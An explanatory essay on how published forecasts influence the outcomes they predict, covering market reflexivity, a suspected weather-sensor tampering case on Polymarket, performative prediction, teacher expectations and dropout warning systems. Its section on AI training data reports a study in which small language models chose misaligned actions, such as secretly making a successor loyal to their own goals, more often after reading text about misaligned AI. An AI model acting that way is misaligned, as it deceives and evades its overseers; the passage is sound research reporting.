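Another approach is to estimate how many price changes are reactions to earlier price changes. Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, did this with a *Hawkes process*, a model that researchers also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The rate of price changes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ).

Here μ is the rate due to outside causes such as news. The sum runs over every earlier price change, and φ is the temporary increase in the rate that follows each one. The area under φ is the *branching ratio*, n, the average number of further changes that each change directly triggers. If n is below 1, it is also the share of all changes that earlier changes triggered. Each outside cause leads to two price changes on average when n is 0.5, and ten when n is 0.9. At n = 1, the expected number is infinite.

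Filimonov and Sornette fitted the model to futures on the S&P 500 share index, using windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes throughout each trading day from 1998 to 2010. Their estimate of n rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to about 0.7 from 2007 onward. They thought trading algorithms were the main source of this short-term feedback.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud disagreed in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013). They allowed a price change to trigger others hours or days later and found that n was close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. Counting these longer delays raises the estimate and removes its upward trend over the years. In their view, reactions had become faster, so more of them fell within a short window, but the market had not become more reflexive.

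*Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process* (2014) provides a simpler estimate, which shows why the window matters. It uses only the mean and variance of the number of price changes per window:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance).

If short windows contain 100 changes on average with a variance of 400, n is about 0.5. Busy periods can last for hours, so the variance grows faster than the mean as the windows get longer. If long windows contain 10,000 changes on average with a variance of 1,000,000, n is about 0.9. The same market can produce both values, and the paper calls for a measure of reflexivity that accounts for the time scale.

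A longer window doesn't solve the problem, because news also comes in busy periods. If a central bank's decision keeps traders occupied all afternoon, the formula can count their separate reactions to the news as reactions to one another. Filimonov and Sornette later argued that such changes in market conditions can push the estimate towards 1 even when the true value is much lower.

In the fitted models, the effect of a price change fades with time. The estimate of n is higher only because it includes more of the small, late effects, not because a price change has more effect after a day than after a minute. Nor does n measure reflexivity in Soros's sense, because it counts price changes that trigger other price changes whether or not anyone's profits are affected.

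### A warm evening in Paris

A trader can also change an outcome directly, rather than through the market price. On Polymarket, a prediction market, people can bet on each day's highest temperature in Paris. Until April 2026, a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport settled these bets. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, its readings jumped to about 22°C. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026), in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that one user won $14,000 on the first jump and one won $20,000 on the second.

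On the second evening, the temperature rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. No neighbouring station recorded either jump, as Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports. The French weather service inspected the equipment and filed a tampering complaint with the airport police. Weather enthusiasts suggested that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but by late April nobody had confirmed the cause.

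If someone did heat the sensor, they changed the measurement and not the weather, much as extra police patrols can raise recorded crime. Traders may also try to influence human sources. The Straits Times mentions an Israeli journalist who said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes.

Ta Nea reports that one trader who bet just before the second jump made 180 times the stake. At that rate, a bet of about $110 would have won $20,000. Those odds imply a market probability of roughly 0.6%. A bettor gains most by causing an outcome that almost nobody expects, whereas a forecaster with a Brier score gains by making the outcome more predictable.

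The reassuring result about small traders doesn't cover a case like this, because a trader with a hairdryer could change the outcome without moving the price. Traders had bet about $1.4 million on the two contracts.

Polymarket switched its Paris bets to a station at Le Bourget Airport on April 19 but did not reverse the payouts. Critics said in Ta Nea that little had changed, because the bets still depended on a single data provider. Using the daily maximum temperature also made the bets easy to manipulate, since one brief false reading could decide the result. A bet on the average temperature would have been much harder to manipulate, because heating the sensor by 5°C for 12 minutes would raise the day's average by only about 0.04°C and the month's by about 0.001°C.

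## Why influence can grow with the forecast horizon

If someone did heat the Paris sensor, they changed the outcome within minutes. A forecast usually takes longer to change an outcome through other people's decisions, so it may have more influence on outcomes further in the future.

Let the response function f_h(p) be the probability of an outcome h periods after someone publishes the forecast p. Influence grows with the horizon if the slope of f_h moves further from zero as h increases. Influence is separate from accuracy. Distant outcomes are usually harder to predict, but a forecaster can be badly wrong about an outcome without affecting it.

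Suppose an education authority publishes the chance that a small secondary school will have fewer than 300 pupils in h years. Some parents avoid a school that seems likely to shrink, so the forecast is self-fulfilling. It will hardly affect next month's numbers, because few families move a child in the middle of a term. Its effect on next year's numbers is also limited, because five of the school's six year groups will be pupils who had enrolled before the forecast came out. The forecast can have a larger effect on numbers in six years, when every pupil will have enrolled after it came out.

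The forecast can also influence more than one set of parents. If it stays on the authority's website, a new set reads it each year. And if the school loses pupils, it may lose funding and drop courses, which gives later parents a better reason to choose another school.

These mechanisms don't always occur together. If everyone forgets the forecast after a month, it can still affect parents choosing a school at that time, but it won't directly influence later parents.

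A forecast's influence also depends on how the question is worded. Like the letter about IndyMac, a forecast might bring the school's closure forward without much changing the chance that the school closes within, say, 30 years.

### Populations that respond gradually

The original machine-learning model of performative prediction has no horizon, because a population responds to each new model immediately and completely. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, made the response depend on the population's previous state as well. In one of their examples, the data in round t follow

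d_t = (1 − δ)d_{t−1} + δD(θ).

Here D(θ) is the data that the model θ would produce once everyone had responded, and δ is the share of the remaining adjustment that happens in each round. If the same model stays in use for k rounds, the share of its full effect that has arrived is

1 − (1 − δ)^k.

With δ = 0.2, 20% of the effect arrives in the first round. The total is 67% after five rounds and 89% after ten.

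Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, interpret the same formula in two ways. A fixed fraction of the people who haven't yet heard about a change may learn of it in each period, or people may respond partly to their past experience. In their main example, a city announces new street parking prices, but some drivers don't notice at first and others find it inconvenient to change their routine.

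Brown and colleagues also describe a population of k equal groups, each of which learns of a new model one round after the group before it. The model's effect grows in equal steps and is complete after k rounds. The school's intake works in much the same way. If the full response slope is 0.6 and each of the six year groups contributes equally, the slope is 0.1 for next year's numbers and 0.6 for those in six years.

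As the slope grows, the report with the best expected score moves further from the honest forecast. Suppose a recession forecast has a full slope of 0.4, a quarter of the remaining effect arrives every three months, and the honest forecast is 30% at every horizon. The best report under the Brier score is then 27.5% at a horizon of three months and about 14% at 15 months.

People's memory of earlier outcomes can also make the total effect larger than the first response. Brown and colleagues give an abstract example that we can restate with the supermarket's sauce. Suppose some customers buy the sauce again, so that average weekly sales are

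10 + 0.6 × last week's sales + 0.6 × the prediction.

If the shop raises its prediction by one jar and keeps it there, sales rise by 0.6 jars in the first week and by 0.96 in the second. The increase approaches 1.5 jars in later weeks. The response slope is therefore below 1 at horizons of one and two weeks and above 1 at horizons of three weeks or more.

This difference determines whether retraining settles. If the shop retrains every week, its prediction equals last week's sales, so each week's sales are 10 + 1.2 times the previous week's and grow without limit. Without the repeat customers, sales would settle at 25 jars. More generally, if both coefficients are ε, the long-run slope is ε/(1 − ε), which reaches 1 when ε is 0.5, the same value at which retraining stops converging. A developer who measured the effect after one week would wrongly conclude that sales would settle under retraining.

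One remedy is to wait before measuring. In the methods of Ray and colleagues, the decision-maker keeps each decision in place for several periods, so that most people have responded before it changes. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) similarly describes judging a single model by its *long-term performative risk*, its loss once the population has adapted to it.

A forecaster's incentive to misreport also depends on when forecasts are scored. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, consider forecasts, such as those of road congestion, that change so often that each is scored before people can respond to it. A forecaster who makes only one such forecast has no reason to misreport, but if there are two, the first can affect the outcome that the second predicts.

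Suppose an event's probability is 60% and would stay there without published forecasts, but each point by which a forecast exceeds 60% raises the next round's probability by 0.3 points. If the second round's score counts 90% as much as the first, the forecaster does best by publishing about 62.9% in the first round. This deliberately overstates the first probability, but it raises the second to 60.9%, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. In the second round the forecaster reports honestly, because no later score depends on that forecast.

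### A single nudge and a sustained one

Once a forecast has had an effect, that effect may fade or grow. Suppose that publishing a forecast one point higher raises the outcome's probability by *a* points in the first period, and that each period's effect is ρ times the effect in the period before. If people see the forecast only once, the response slope at horizon h is

aρ^(h−1).

If the forecast stays in view and gives people the same nudge in every period, the effects add up to

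a(1 − ρ^h)/(1 − ρ),

or simply ah when ρ is exactly 1. The table shows the slopes for a = 0.05.

| Horizon (periods) | Single, ρ = 0.9 | Sustained, ρ = 0.9 | Single, ρ = 1.1 | Sustained, ρ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.234 | 0.081 | 0.386 |
| 12 | 0.016 | 0.359 | 0.143 | 1.069 |
| 24 | 0.004 | 0.460 | 0.448 | 4.425 |

With ρ = 0.9, the single nudge has lost over two-thirds of its effect by period 12, while the sustained one has grown to about seven times its initial effect. The sustained effect approaches a limit of a/(1 − ρ), which is 0.5 here. With ρ = 1.1, even the single nudge's effect grows. Influence therefore grows with the horizon for any positive ρ if the forecast is a standing one, but only for ρ above 1 if people see the forecast once.

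Growth with ρ above 1 must also stop eventually. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, so a slope of 4.4 can hold over a range of only about 23 percentage points in the published forecast. Similarly, the conglomerates' growth reinforced itself only until they ran out of companies large enough to buy.

The gradual response in Brown and colleagues' model is a sustained nudge with ρ = 1 − δ, so their formula for the share of the effect that has arrived assumes that the forecast stays in place. If the education authority withdrew its forecast after a year, the model would imply that parents gradually returned to their earlier choices.

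Tsoy and colleagues assume in their model that ρ is always below 1, so the effect of any single forecast fades. In a real case, feedback or chaos could push ρ above 1, while later events that weaken the effect would push it below 1. Only measurements can show which is stronger.

If ρ is negative, the effect changes direction. For example, farmers who read a forecast of high wheat prices may plant more wheat, which lowers the price at the next harvest. If they respond to that low price by planting less, the price rises a year later. The same forecast is then self-defeating at a horizon of one harvest and self-fulfilling at two.

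Real effects don't have to follow a constant ρ. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a more general model, in which the data can depend in any way on every model deployed so far. A forecast might then have no effect for ten years and a large one in the eleventh, perhaps because a government refers to it when a contract is due for renewal.

### Weather, climate and epidemics

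Tomorrow's weather and the climate in 2100 seem to illustrate how influence can grow with the forecast horizon. A forecast of rain tomorrow may persuade people to carry umbrellas, but it won't change the rain. The average temperature in 2100 depends on decades of decisions about energy and land that people have not yet made. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives separate temperature projections for different emissions scenarios, and Boeken and colleagues use these projections as an example of a conditional forecast.

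However, the comparison proves only that human choices matter more for the distant climate than for tomorrow's weather. It doesn't prove that climate projections change those choices. In a simple case, the response slope is a product:

slope = (change in choices per unit of forecast) × (change in outcome per unit of choices).

The second factor is much larger for 2100 than for tomorrow, but the first could still be close to zero. If scientists projected 2.9°C of warming instead of 2.7°C, governments might build the same power stations.

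Weather is also an unusual example of short-horizon forecasting, since a traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts within half an hour. A fairer test of the horizon's effect would compare forecasts of the same thing at different horizons.

*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) collected forecasts of cases and deaths from 13 teams over ten weeks in late 2020. The teams forecast one to four weeks ahead, but the study focused on the one- and two-week forecasts because new public health measures would affect them less. The researchers distinguished these forecasts from longer-term projections of what would happen under a given policy, which they said usually can't be checked directly against later data.

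The forecasts for Germany on October 19 ranged from a return to lower case numbers to exponential growth. Several models correctly predicted a rise, but the curve then flattened, presumably because of a partial lockdown and a change in testing. Some models predicted deaths better than a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, but they beat the baseline for cases only at shorter horizons. This is probably because people die some time after they catch the virus, so a larger share of next month's deaths than of next month's cases will come from infections that have already happened.

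These results support the idea that outcomes further in the future are less settled when the forecast is made. They don't measure the influence of forecasts, because a government may impose a lockdown after seeing case numbers rise even if nobody has published a forecast.

Austria provides better evidence that officials used a forecast. A 2020 law allowed stay-at-home orders only if the health system was in danger of running out of capacity. An advisory commission judged that intensive care units could cope as long as Covid-19 patients occupied no more than 33% of their beds. Three modelling teams jointly published weekly forecasts of how many beds these patients would need. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* (Bicher, Zuba and colleagues, 2022) describes what followed.

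On October 30, the group predicted that the number of Covid-19 patients in intensive care would rise from 263 to 681, or 34% of all beds, within 15 days. The health minister cited the forecast when he called for a second lockdown. The actual number was 585 on November 14, and it peaked at 709 on November 25.

The lockdown may explain some of the difference between 681 and 585, but the forecast may also have been too high. Patients usually reach intensive care some time after infection, so a lockdown in early November would have affected intensive care numbers more at the end of the month than on November 14. If so, the forecast had more influence on the count four weeks away than on the November 14 count it predicted. It is also hard to know how much the forecast added to the minister's other reasons for acting, and the account comes from the forecasters.

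The Austrian group decided from the start not to publish longer-term scenarios, but for a different reason from Bracher and colleagues. Small errors multiply in an epidemic, so the group thought accurate forecasts were typically possible only several days ahead. It also worried that politicians would mistake a hypothetical scenario for a prediction. Bicher and colleagues contrast their approach with Britain's, where a worst-case scenario of 250,000 deaths under existing policy preceded much stricter measures in March 2020. A long-range projection can evidently influence a government even when forecasters doubt its accuracy.

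### Promises about distant interest rates

In a standard economic model, announcements about interest rates have a larger effect today the further ahead they apply. Central banks use *forward guidance*, or statements about future interest rates, to influence the economy now. *The Power of Forward Guidance Revisited* (McKay, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2015) considers a three-month cut of one percentage point in the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation). In the model, promising this cut for five years from now raises today's inflation 18 times as much as making the cut now.

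The result follows from two assumptions. First, households decide whether to spend in one quarter or the next based on the interest rate between them. If the rate will be lower in five years, households prefer spending before the cut to spending after it, but have no reason to prefer one earlier quarter to another. They therefore raise their spending by 1% immediately and keep it there for five years. Second, firms set prices according to the demand they expect, so today's inflation depends on the whole period of higher spending. The effect is a sum over 20 quarters with the same form as the sustained nudge. With ρ = 0.99, (1 − ρ^20)/(1 − ρ) is about 18.

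The model explains one way distance could strengthen an announcement, by giving people more time to act on it. But it doesn't quite show that influence grows with the forecast horizon, because the effect is on today's economy and only the promised action is distant. A central bank also controls the interest rate it makes promises about, whereas most forecasters don't control what they predict.

Most economists doubt that real announcements are this powerful. Del Negro, Giannoni and Patterson (2012) named the problem in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle*. They compared standard models with changes in professional forecasts around Federal Reserve announcements. In the 2023 version, the measured effects were positive, but the effect on expected output was 28 times smaller than the models implied, and the effect on expected inflation was 8 times smaller. The comparison uses forecasters' expectations,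 so it doesn't directly measure what happened to the economy.

One explanation is that households can't plan as freely as the model assumes. Someone who may reach a borrowing limit next year has little reason to respond to an interest rate five years away, and people who keep savings for emergencies don't want to spend them now. When McKay and colleagues added these features, the effect of a promise about a date five years away fell to about 40% of that in the standard model, and a promise about a date ten years away had almost no effect on current output. Del Negro and colleagues get a similar reduction by assuming that households have a constant chance of dying in each period, so the distant future matters less for the economy as a whole. Iván Werning has objected that borrowing limits don't necessarily weaken the effect. If everyone's income, assets and borrowing limits rise in proportion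 to the economy, distant promises may be as powerful as before.

People may also doubt the promise or draw a different conclusion from it. In August 2011, the Federal Reserve announced that interest rates would probably stay very low until at least mid-2013. Government bond yields fell, but yields on risky corporate bonds rose. Del Negro and colleagues think forecasters may have taken the announcement as bad news about the economy, in which case it could have discouraged the spending it was meant to encourage.

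Eggertsson and Schüle (2024), in *The Forward Guidance Puzzle Is Not a Puzzle*, blame a different assumption, which is that the central bank does nothing between its announcement and the promised cut. Higher expected inflation then lowers the real interest rate, which increases spending and raises inflation again. In a simplified version of their model, the effect of the promise is multiplied by

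1 + κσ

for each additional quarter before the cut. Here σ measures how strongly spending responds to the real interest rate, and κ how strongly inflation responds to output. Because this factor is above 1, more distant promises have larger effects.

Central banks normally raise interest rates when inflation or output is too high. If the bank continues to do so while people wait for the promised cut, the factor becomes

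(1 + κσ)/(1 + σ(φ_π κ + φ_y)),

where φ_π and φ_y are the strengths of the bank's reactions to inflation and output. With the values Eggertsson and Schüle use, the factor falls from about 1.006 to 0.80. A promised cut five years away then has only about 1% of the effect of an immediate one. (Their full model, in which firms also consider future inflation when setting prices, grows much faster if the bank does nothing.)

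They argue that the strong version has occurred. During the Great Depression, American policymakers changed their approach to monetary policy four times between 1933 and 1938, beginning when President Roosevelt abandoned the gold standard and aimed to return prices to their 1926 level. The model's predictions were broadly consistent with actual output and inflation. Four episodes in one decade are limited evidence, especially since the government changed other policies at the same time. Still, the condition in their argument applies to other forecasts too. For example, if the education authority gave the school extra money as soon as its numbers fell, the forecast's effect might shrink each year instead of growing.

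### Choices, forecasts and foresight

The temperature in 2100 depends on human choices, but perhaps not on any particular projection. Even where a forecast does affect the outcome, a forecaster who wants to steer the outcome has to foresee that effect, and this usually becomes harder as the horizon lengthens. Suppose a forecaster knows that publishing a higher probability will change an event's real probability, but can't tell in which direction. The slope of the real probability against the published one is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3, and in either case a forecast of 30% would be correct. For a yes-or-no event, the expected score depends only on the average of the possible response functions. Here that average is flat at 30%, so the honest report of 30% has the best expected score, even though any other report would change the event's real probability.

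If the forecaster is 75% sure that the slope is positive, then the average slope is 0.15 and the best report under the Brier score is about 25.7%. A forecaster who is certain that the slope is positive would publish 15%.

Influence can therefore grow with the horizon while the incentive to steer shrinks. Suppose the size of the slope, and so the forecast's influence on the outcome, doubles from 0.2 at one year to 0.4 at ten years, but the forecaster's confidence that the slope is positive falls from 90% to 60%. The average slope then falls from 0.16 to 0.08, and the best report moves from 25.3% to 28.1%, closer to the honest forecast.

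## What studies show about effects that build up or fade

In theory, a forecast's influence can grow or fade, so researchers have to measure which happens. They have studied this longest in schools, by tracking the effects of teachers' expectations.

There are plausible arguments both that self-fulfilling effects build up over time and that they fade. A child whose teacher expects little may get easier work, learn less, and reach the next class with weaker results, which lower the next teacher's expectations too. But the next teacher may instead notice that the child is more able than the results suggest, and the effect would then fade. In the book chapter *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?*, the psychologist Lee Jussim points out that each argument seems to need no data until one hears the other.

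### Teachers' expectations from one year to the next

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (Hill and Jones, 2021) reports that the gains Rosenthal and Jacobson found among their randomly chosen pupils did not carry over into later years. Rosenthal soon repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country and found no effect. *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) found that only slightly over a third of later replications had a statistically significant result. That is far more than chance would produce, and it is what one would expect if the effect is real but most experiments were too small to detect it reliably.

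Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 synthesis of 18 such experiments suggests another reason the results varied. Telling teachers that a pupil was about to make great progress had an effect mainly when the teachers had known the pupil for two weeks or less. Teachers who already knew the class seem to have trusted their own impressions. The effect was also relatively large in seventh grade, when many American children start at a new school. An old forecast might regain its influence when a child changes schools, if the child's file moves too. But the experiments did not follow children from one school to the next, so they can't show that any effect lasted.

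Other researchers have recorded the expectations teachers form on their own and adjusted for pupils' earlier results. They typically find effects of 0.1 to 0.2, which means roughly that raising a teacher's expectation by one standard deviation raises achievement by that fraction of a standard deviation. *Do Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Accumulate or Dissipate?* argues that when a pupil has several teachers, this figure already includes all their effects, because the pupil's results reflect every teacher that year.

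By the chapter's count, four studies had tested whether the effects accumulate over time. Rosenthal and Jacobson's was the first, and the latest was by Smith, Jussim and Eccles (1999), who followed pupils from sixth-grade mathematics classes to the end of high school. None found that the effects accumulated, and all found that they faded at least somewhat.

One of the four, Ray Rist's 1970 study, can be read differently. It described how teachers judged young children largely by their social class and treated them accordingly. *Teacher Expectations Matter* (Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang, 2018) cites it as a case in which children eventually became what their teachers had expected. Both readings could be right, since an effect can weaken each year and still leave a visible difference.

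Hill and Jones used far more data, about 2.5 million test results from North Carolina's public schools between 2007 and 2013. Each year, teachers rated every pupil's mastery of a subject on a four-level scale, after the state test but before they saw the scores. Because a high rating may simply reflect a good pupil, the researchers measured how generously each teacher rated pupils in other years, then compared the same pupil's results under more and less generous teachers. A rating one level higher raised that year's test score by 0.067 standard deviations.

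Generous marking can't explain this, because the tests were multiple-choice and teachers did not mark them. The optimism of a pupil's next-year teacher was almost unrelated to the pupil's score this year, so improving pupils probably weren't simply going to more optimistic teachers. Optimistic teachers may still differ in other ways that help pupils, although Hill and Jones adjusted for how much each teacher's pupils usually learned.

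A year later, the effect had gone: the estimate was −0.002 standard deviations, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was about 0.016. This implies that at most a quarter of the original effect survived, a persistence (ρ) of no more than about 0.25 a year. True persistence could be somewhat higher, because the method compares the same pupil's scores across years, so a gain that lasted through all the later years would be partly counted as the pupil's normal level.

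The exception was the roughly 3% of pupils who had the same teacher two years running. For them, a rating one level higher at the end of the first year raised the second year's score by about 0.18 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.38, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Hill and Jones suggest that a rating made a year early is less accurate and so can influence the result more. A simpler explanation is that the teacher who held the expectation was still there to act on it.

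Effects could be larger for some children than they are on average. Jussim and Harber thought that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies might occur among pupils from stigmatised groups. Speybroeck, Kuppens and colleagues (2012) studied 3,948 kindergarten children in *The Role of Teachers' Expectations in the Association between Children's SES*. They found that teachers' expectations accounted for part of the link between family background and later achievement in language and maths. They adjusted for earlier achievement, but teachers may have known things about the children that earlier tests did not measure.

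The North Carolina results give little evidence that disadvantaged pupils are much more sensitive. The same-year effect was 0.066 for the poorest pupils and 0.069 for those who were not disadvantaged. It was slightly smaller for Black pupils than for white pupils, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Ten years to a degree

Papageorge and colleagues found an effect that lasted much longer. They used a national survey of American students who were in tenth grade in 2002. Two of each student's teachers predicted how far the student would go in education, and the survey followed the students until 2012, eight years after they were due to leave high school. The main measure, according to Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations*, was whether a teacher expected the student to complete a four-year degree.

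The two teachers often made different predictions about the same student. If both knew roughly the same facts, one teacher's prediction could control for whatever made the student promising, and any remaining link between the other teacher's prediction and the outcome would be the effect of the expectation. Among the roughly 6,000 students analyzed, expectations that were 10% higher raised the likelihood of completing a degree by about 1.2%, from the overall rate of 45% to about 45.5%.

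This result depends on the disagreements being close to random. A teacher who predicted a degree when a colleague didn't may have noticed real talent that the colleague missed, and the estimate would then be too high.

Even if the estimate is right, the response slope is modest. Teachers were too optimistic on average, so their expectations exceeded the actual completion rate. If the estimate describes a typical student, a one-point rise in expectations therefore adds somewhat less than 0.12 points to the chance of a degree. With a slope that small, a forecaster would gain little from steering the outcome.

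The difference in outcomes probably explains why the effect on test scores disappears within a year while the effect on degrees lasts ten. Pupils take a new test every year, and each result depends mostly on recent teaching, whereas a degree depends on a few decisions that students make at about 18 and don't easily reverse. Students whose tenth-grade teachers expected more of them had better grades, did more homework, and had higher expectations of themselves two years later, when they had to decide whether to apply to college. The teachers' influence may have needed to last only those two years, with enrollment keeping the students working toward a degree afterward.

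Teachers' optimism helped students finish college. White teachers were less over-optimistic about Black students than about white students, which made their forecasts for Black students more accurate. Papageorge and colleagues therefore conclude that this accuracy put Black students at a disadvantage.

### Song charts and growth forecasts

Researchers can rarely see how a false expectation gets corrected in schools, but Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts observed this in an online music market they created for *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). More than 12,000 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands, see how often others had downloaded each one, and download any they liked. The researchers then inverted the popularity ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular, and let new downloads add to the false counts.

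For most songs, the false ranking became true because songs that falsely appeared popular attracted more downloads. But the very best songs eventually recovered their popularity, because people could listen before they chose and a good song kept gaining new listeners even when it was ranked low. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because they followed the ranking to music they didn't like.

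This was a true experiment, so it gives better evidence of cause and effect than the school surveys. It also shows that the same false information can have a lasting effect on one outcome and a temporary effect on another. But downloads were free and the market existed only for research, so the speed of the recovery is weak evidence of how quickly markets recover when mistakes are expensive.

Governments and firms can spend heavily because of a forecast. Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems studied the International Monetary Fund's growth forecasts in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (2022). The head of the IMF's team for a country, or mission chief, strongly influences the country's forecast, and some chiefs are consistently more optimistic than others. Because chiefs move between countries, the researchers could separate a chief's usual optimism from a country's actual prospects.

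Countries with over-optimistic forecasts were more likely to suffer recessions later. The cause seems to have been debt that governments and private borrowers built up in the meantime. A forecast of strong growth was therefore self-defeating at a horizon of several years. Of the cases here, this comes closest to an influence that appears only after a delay, because debt has to build up before it can cause a recession. The forecasts may not be the only cause, however, because the mission chiefs who make them also advise governments on policy, and an optimistic chief may give different advice as well as different forecasts.

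### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools years to act on its forecasts. The state education department launched it in 2012 to predict whether pupils in grades 5 to 8 would graduate from high school on time, so an eighth-grader's forecast came almost five years before the outcome. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil, including test scores, family income and school size, to label them low, moderate or high risk. High-school counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new students needed attention first.

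These forecasts were meant to be self-defeating, since a high-risk label should bring help that keeps the student in school. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested whether the labels had this effect, using predictions and outcomes for about 215,000 students. The system ranked students well by risk. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of the high-risk students.

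To find the effect of the label itself, they used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The system labelled students high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below roughly 75.5%. Students with predicted chances of 75% and 76% are nearly identical, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would show the label's effect.

Students just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate than those just outside it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.0 to 11.6 points. For students moved from low to moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. Although the data covered the whole state, only 1,888 students were close enough to the high-risk cutoff to be included in the comparison.

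The study's data are compatible with no effect and with an effect of 5 points, which would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study therefore does not prove that the predictions did nothing, though it is easy to misread that way. The method also could not detect any influence that did not depend on the label. For example, if a counsellor looked at the predicted probabilities and helped everyone below 80%, students on both sides of the cutoff would benefit equally.

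Shorter trials of similar systems also found little effect. In one, about half of 73 Midwestern schools introduced a warning system, and after a year those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. So the weak effect in Wisconsin doesn't seem to result from a strong early effect wearing off.

The system's forecasts also consistently understated students' chances of graduating, and most of this gap must be ordinary forecasting error rather than influence. White students with a predicted chance of around 35%, for example, graduated about 80% of the time. Successful help would produce an error in this direction, because the developers trained the models on earlier students, many of whom had never had a label. But help that added perhaps 5 points would explain little of a 45-point gap.

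Schools may have lacked the means to act. About two-thirds of districts logged on regularly, so many educators did see the forecasts. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to respond to a score and kept no systematic record of what they did. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, most of them in poor urban districts. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was students' lack of access to well-resourced schools and neighbourhoods, which a counsellor with a list of at-risk students can't change. They also calculate that the state could have targeted help just as effectively using only information about schools and districts.

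### Predictions about AI in AI training data

Some researchers worry that predictions of dangerous AI could help bring it about. A large language model first learns from a large collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. That text includes warnings, research papers and science fiction about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that later acts as an AI assistant might behave like the AI systems described in those texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*.

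Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and varied only the text about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in difficult situations making harmful (*misaligned*) choices for one version and good choices for the other. Each model then answered thousands of questions by choosing between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to its own goals.

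The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misaligned AI, which described situations similar to those in the questions, raised this to 51%. On 1,503 other questions with no matching documents, both models chose the misaligned action 40% of the time, so the extra documents had no general effect. Random guessing would produce 50%, so the change from 45% to 51% may partly reflect a model that often had no clear preference.

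Other changes to the text had larger effects. Removing discussion of AI lowered the misaligned share from 45% to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. On the questions without matching documents, the share fell from 40% to 22% and 6%, respectively. The drop after removing discussion of AI suggests that existing writing about AI leads small models to make misaligned choices more often. But the filter also removed most other discussion of AI, so the drop doesn't show that predictions of misalignment are responsible.

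After pretraining, developers use *post-training* to teach a model to be helpful and avoid harm. After this stage, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

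Timing also affected how long the effects lasted. Before post-training, documents had a larger effect when researchers added them near the end of pretraining, even though they used only about a tenth as many. Some models that read about misaligned AI at this stage remained more misaligned after post-training. An online summary of *Alignment Pretraining* adds that further training on harmless material moved models back towards their earlier rates of misaligned choices. Post-training may therefore have hidden some of the effect without removing it.

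The experiment did not include long-running interaction between a model and the people around it. The models chose between two written answers and never carried out an action. Tice and colleagues could train each version only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance, and their post-training left out methods that leading companies now use. The added documents were mostly accounts of what AI systems did, while a forecast gives a probability that something will happen. The results support a link between text about AI and a small model's answers, but they are weak evidence that publishing a forecast of misaligned AI makes it more likely.

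### Why some effects last

Repetition has the most direct support, because the North Carolina study observed pupils with and without it. The effect of an expectation disappeared when pupils moved to a new teacher and seems to have continued when they kept the same one. But repetition is not enough by itself. Wisconsin issued new predictions every year from fifth to eighth grade, and schools still may not have been able to make much use of them.

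An effect can also outlast the belief that caused it if someone has made a commitment. A student who has enrolled in college no longer needs a tenth-grade teacher's encouragement in the same way, and a country that has borrowed against a growth forecast still owes the money after the IMF revises the figure. In these two cases, the ones with effects over several years, the forecast had to influence people only until they committed themselves, so its long-term effect depended on what happened over a much shorter period.

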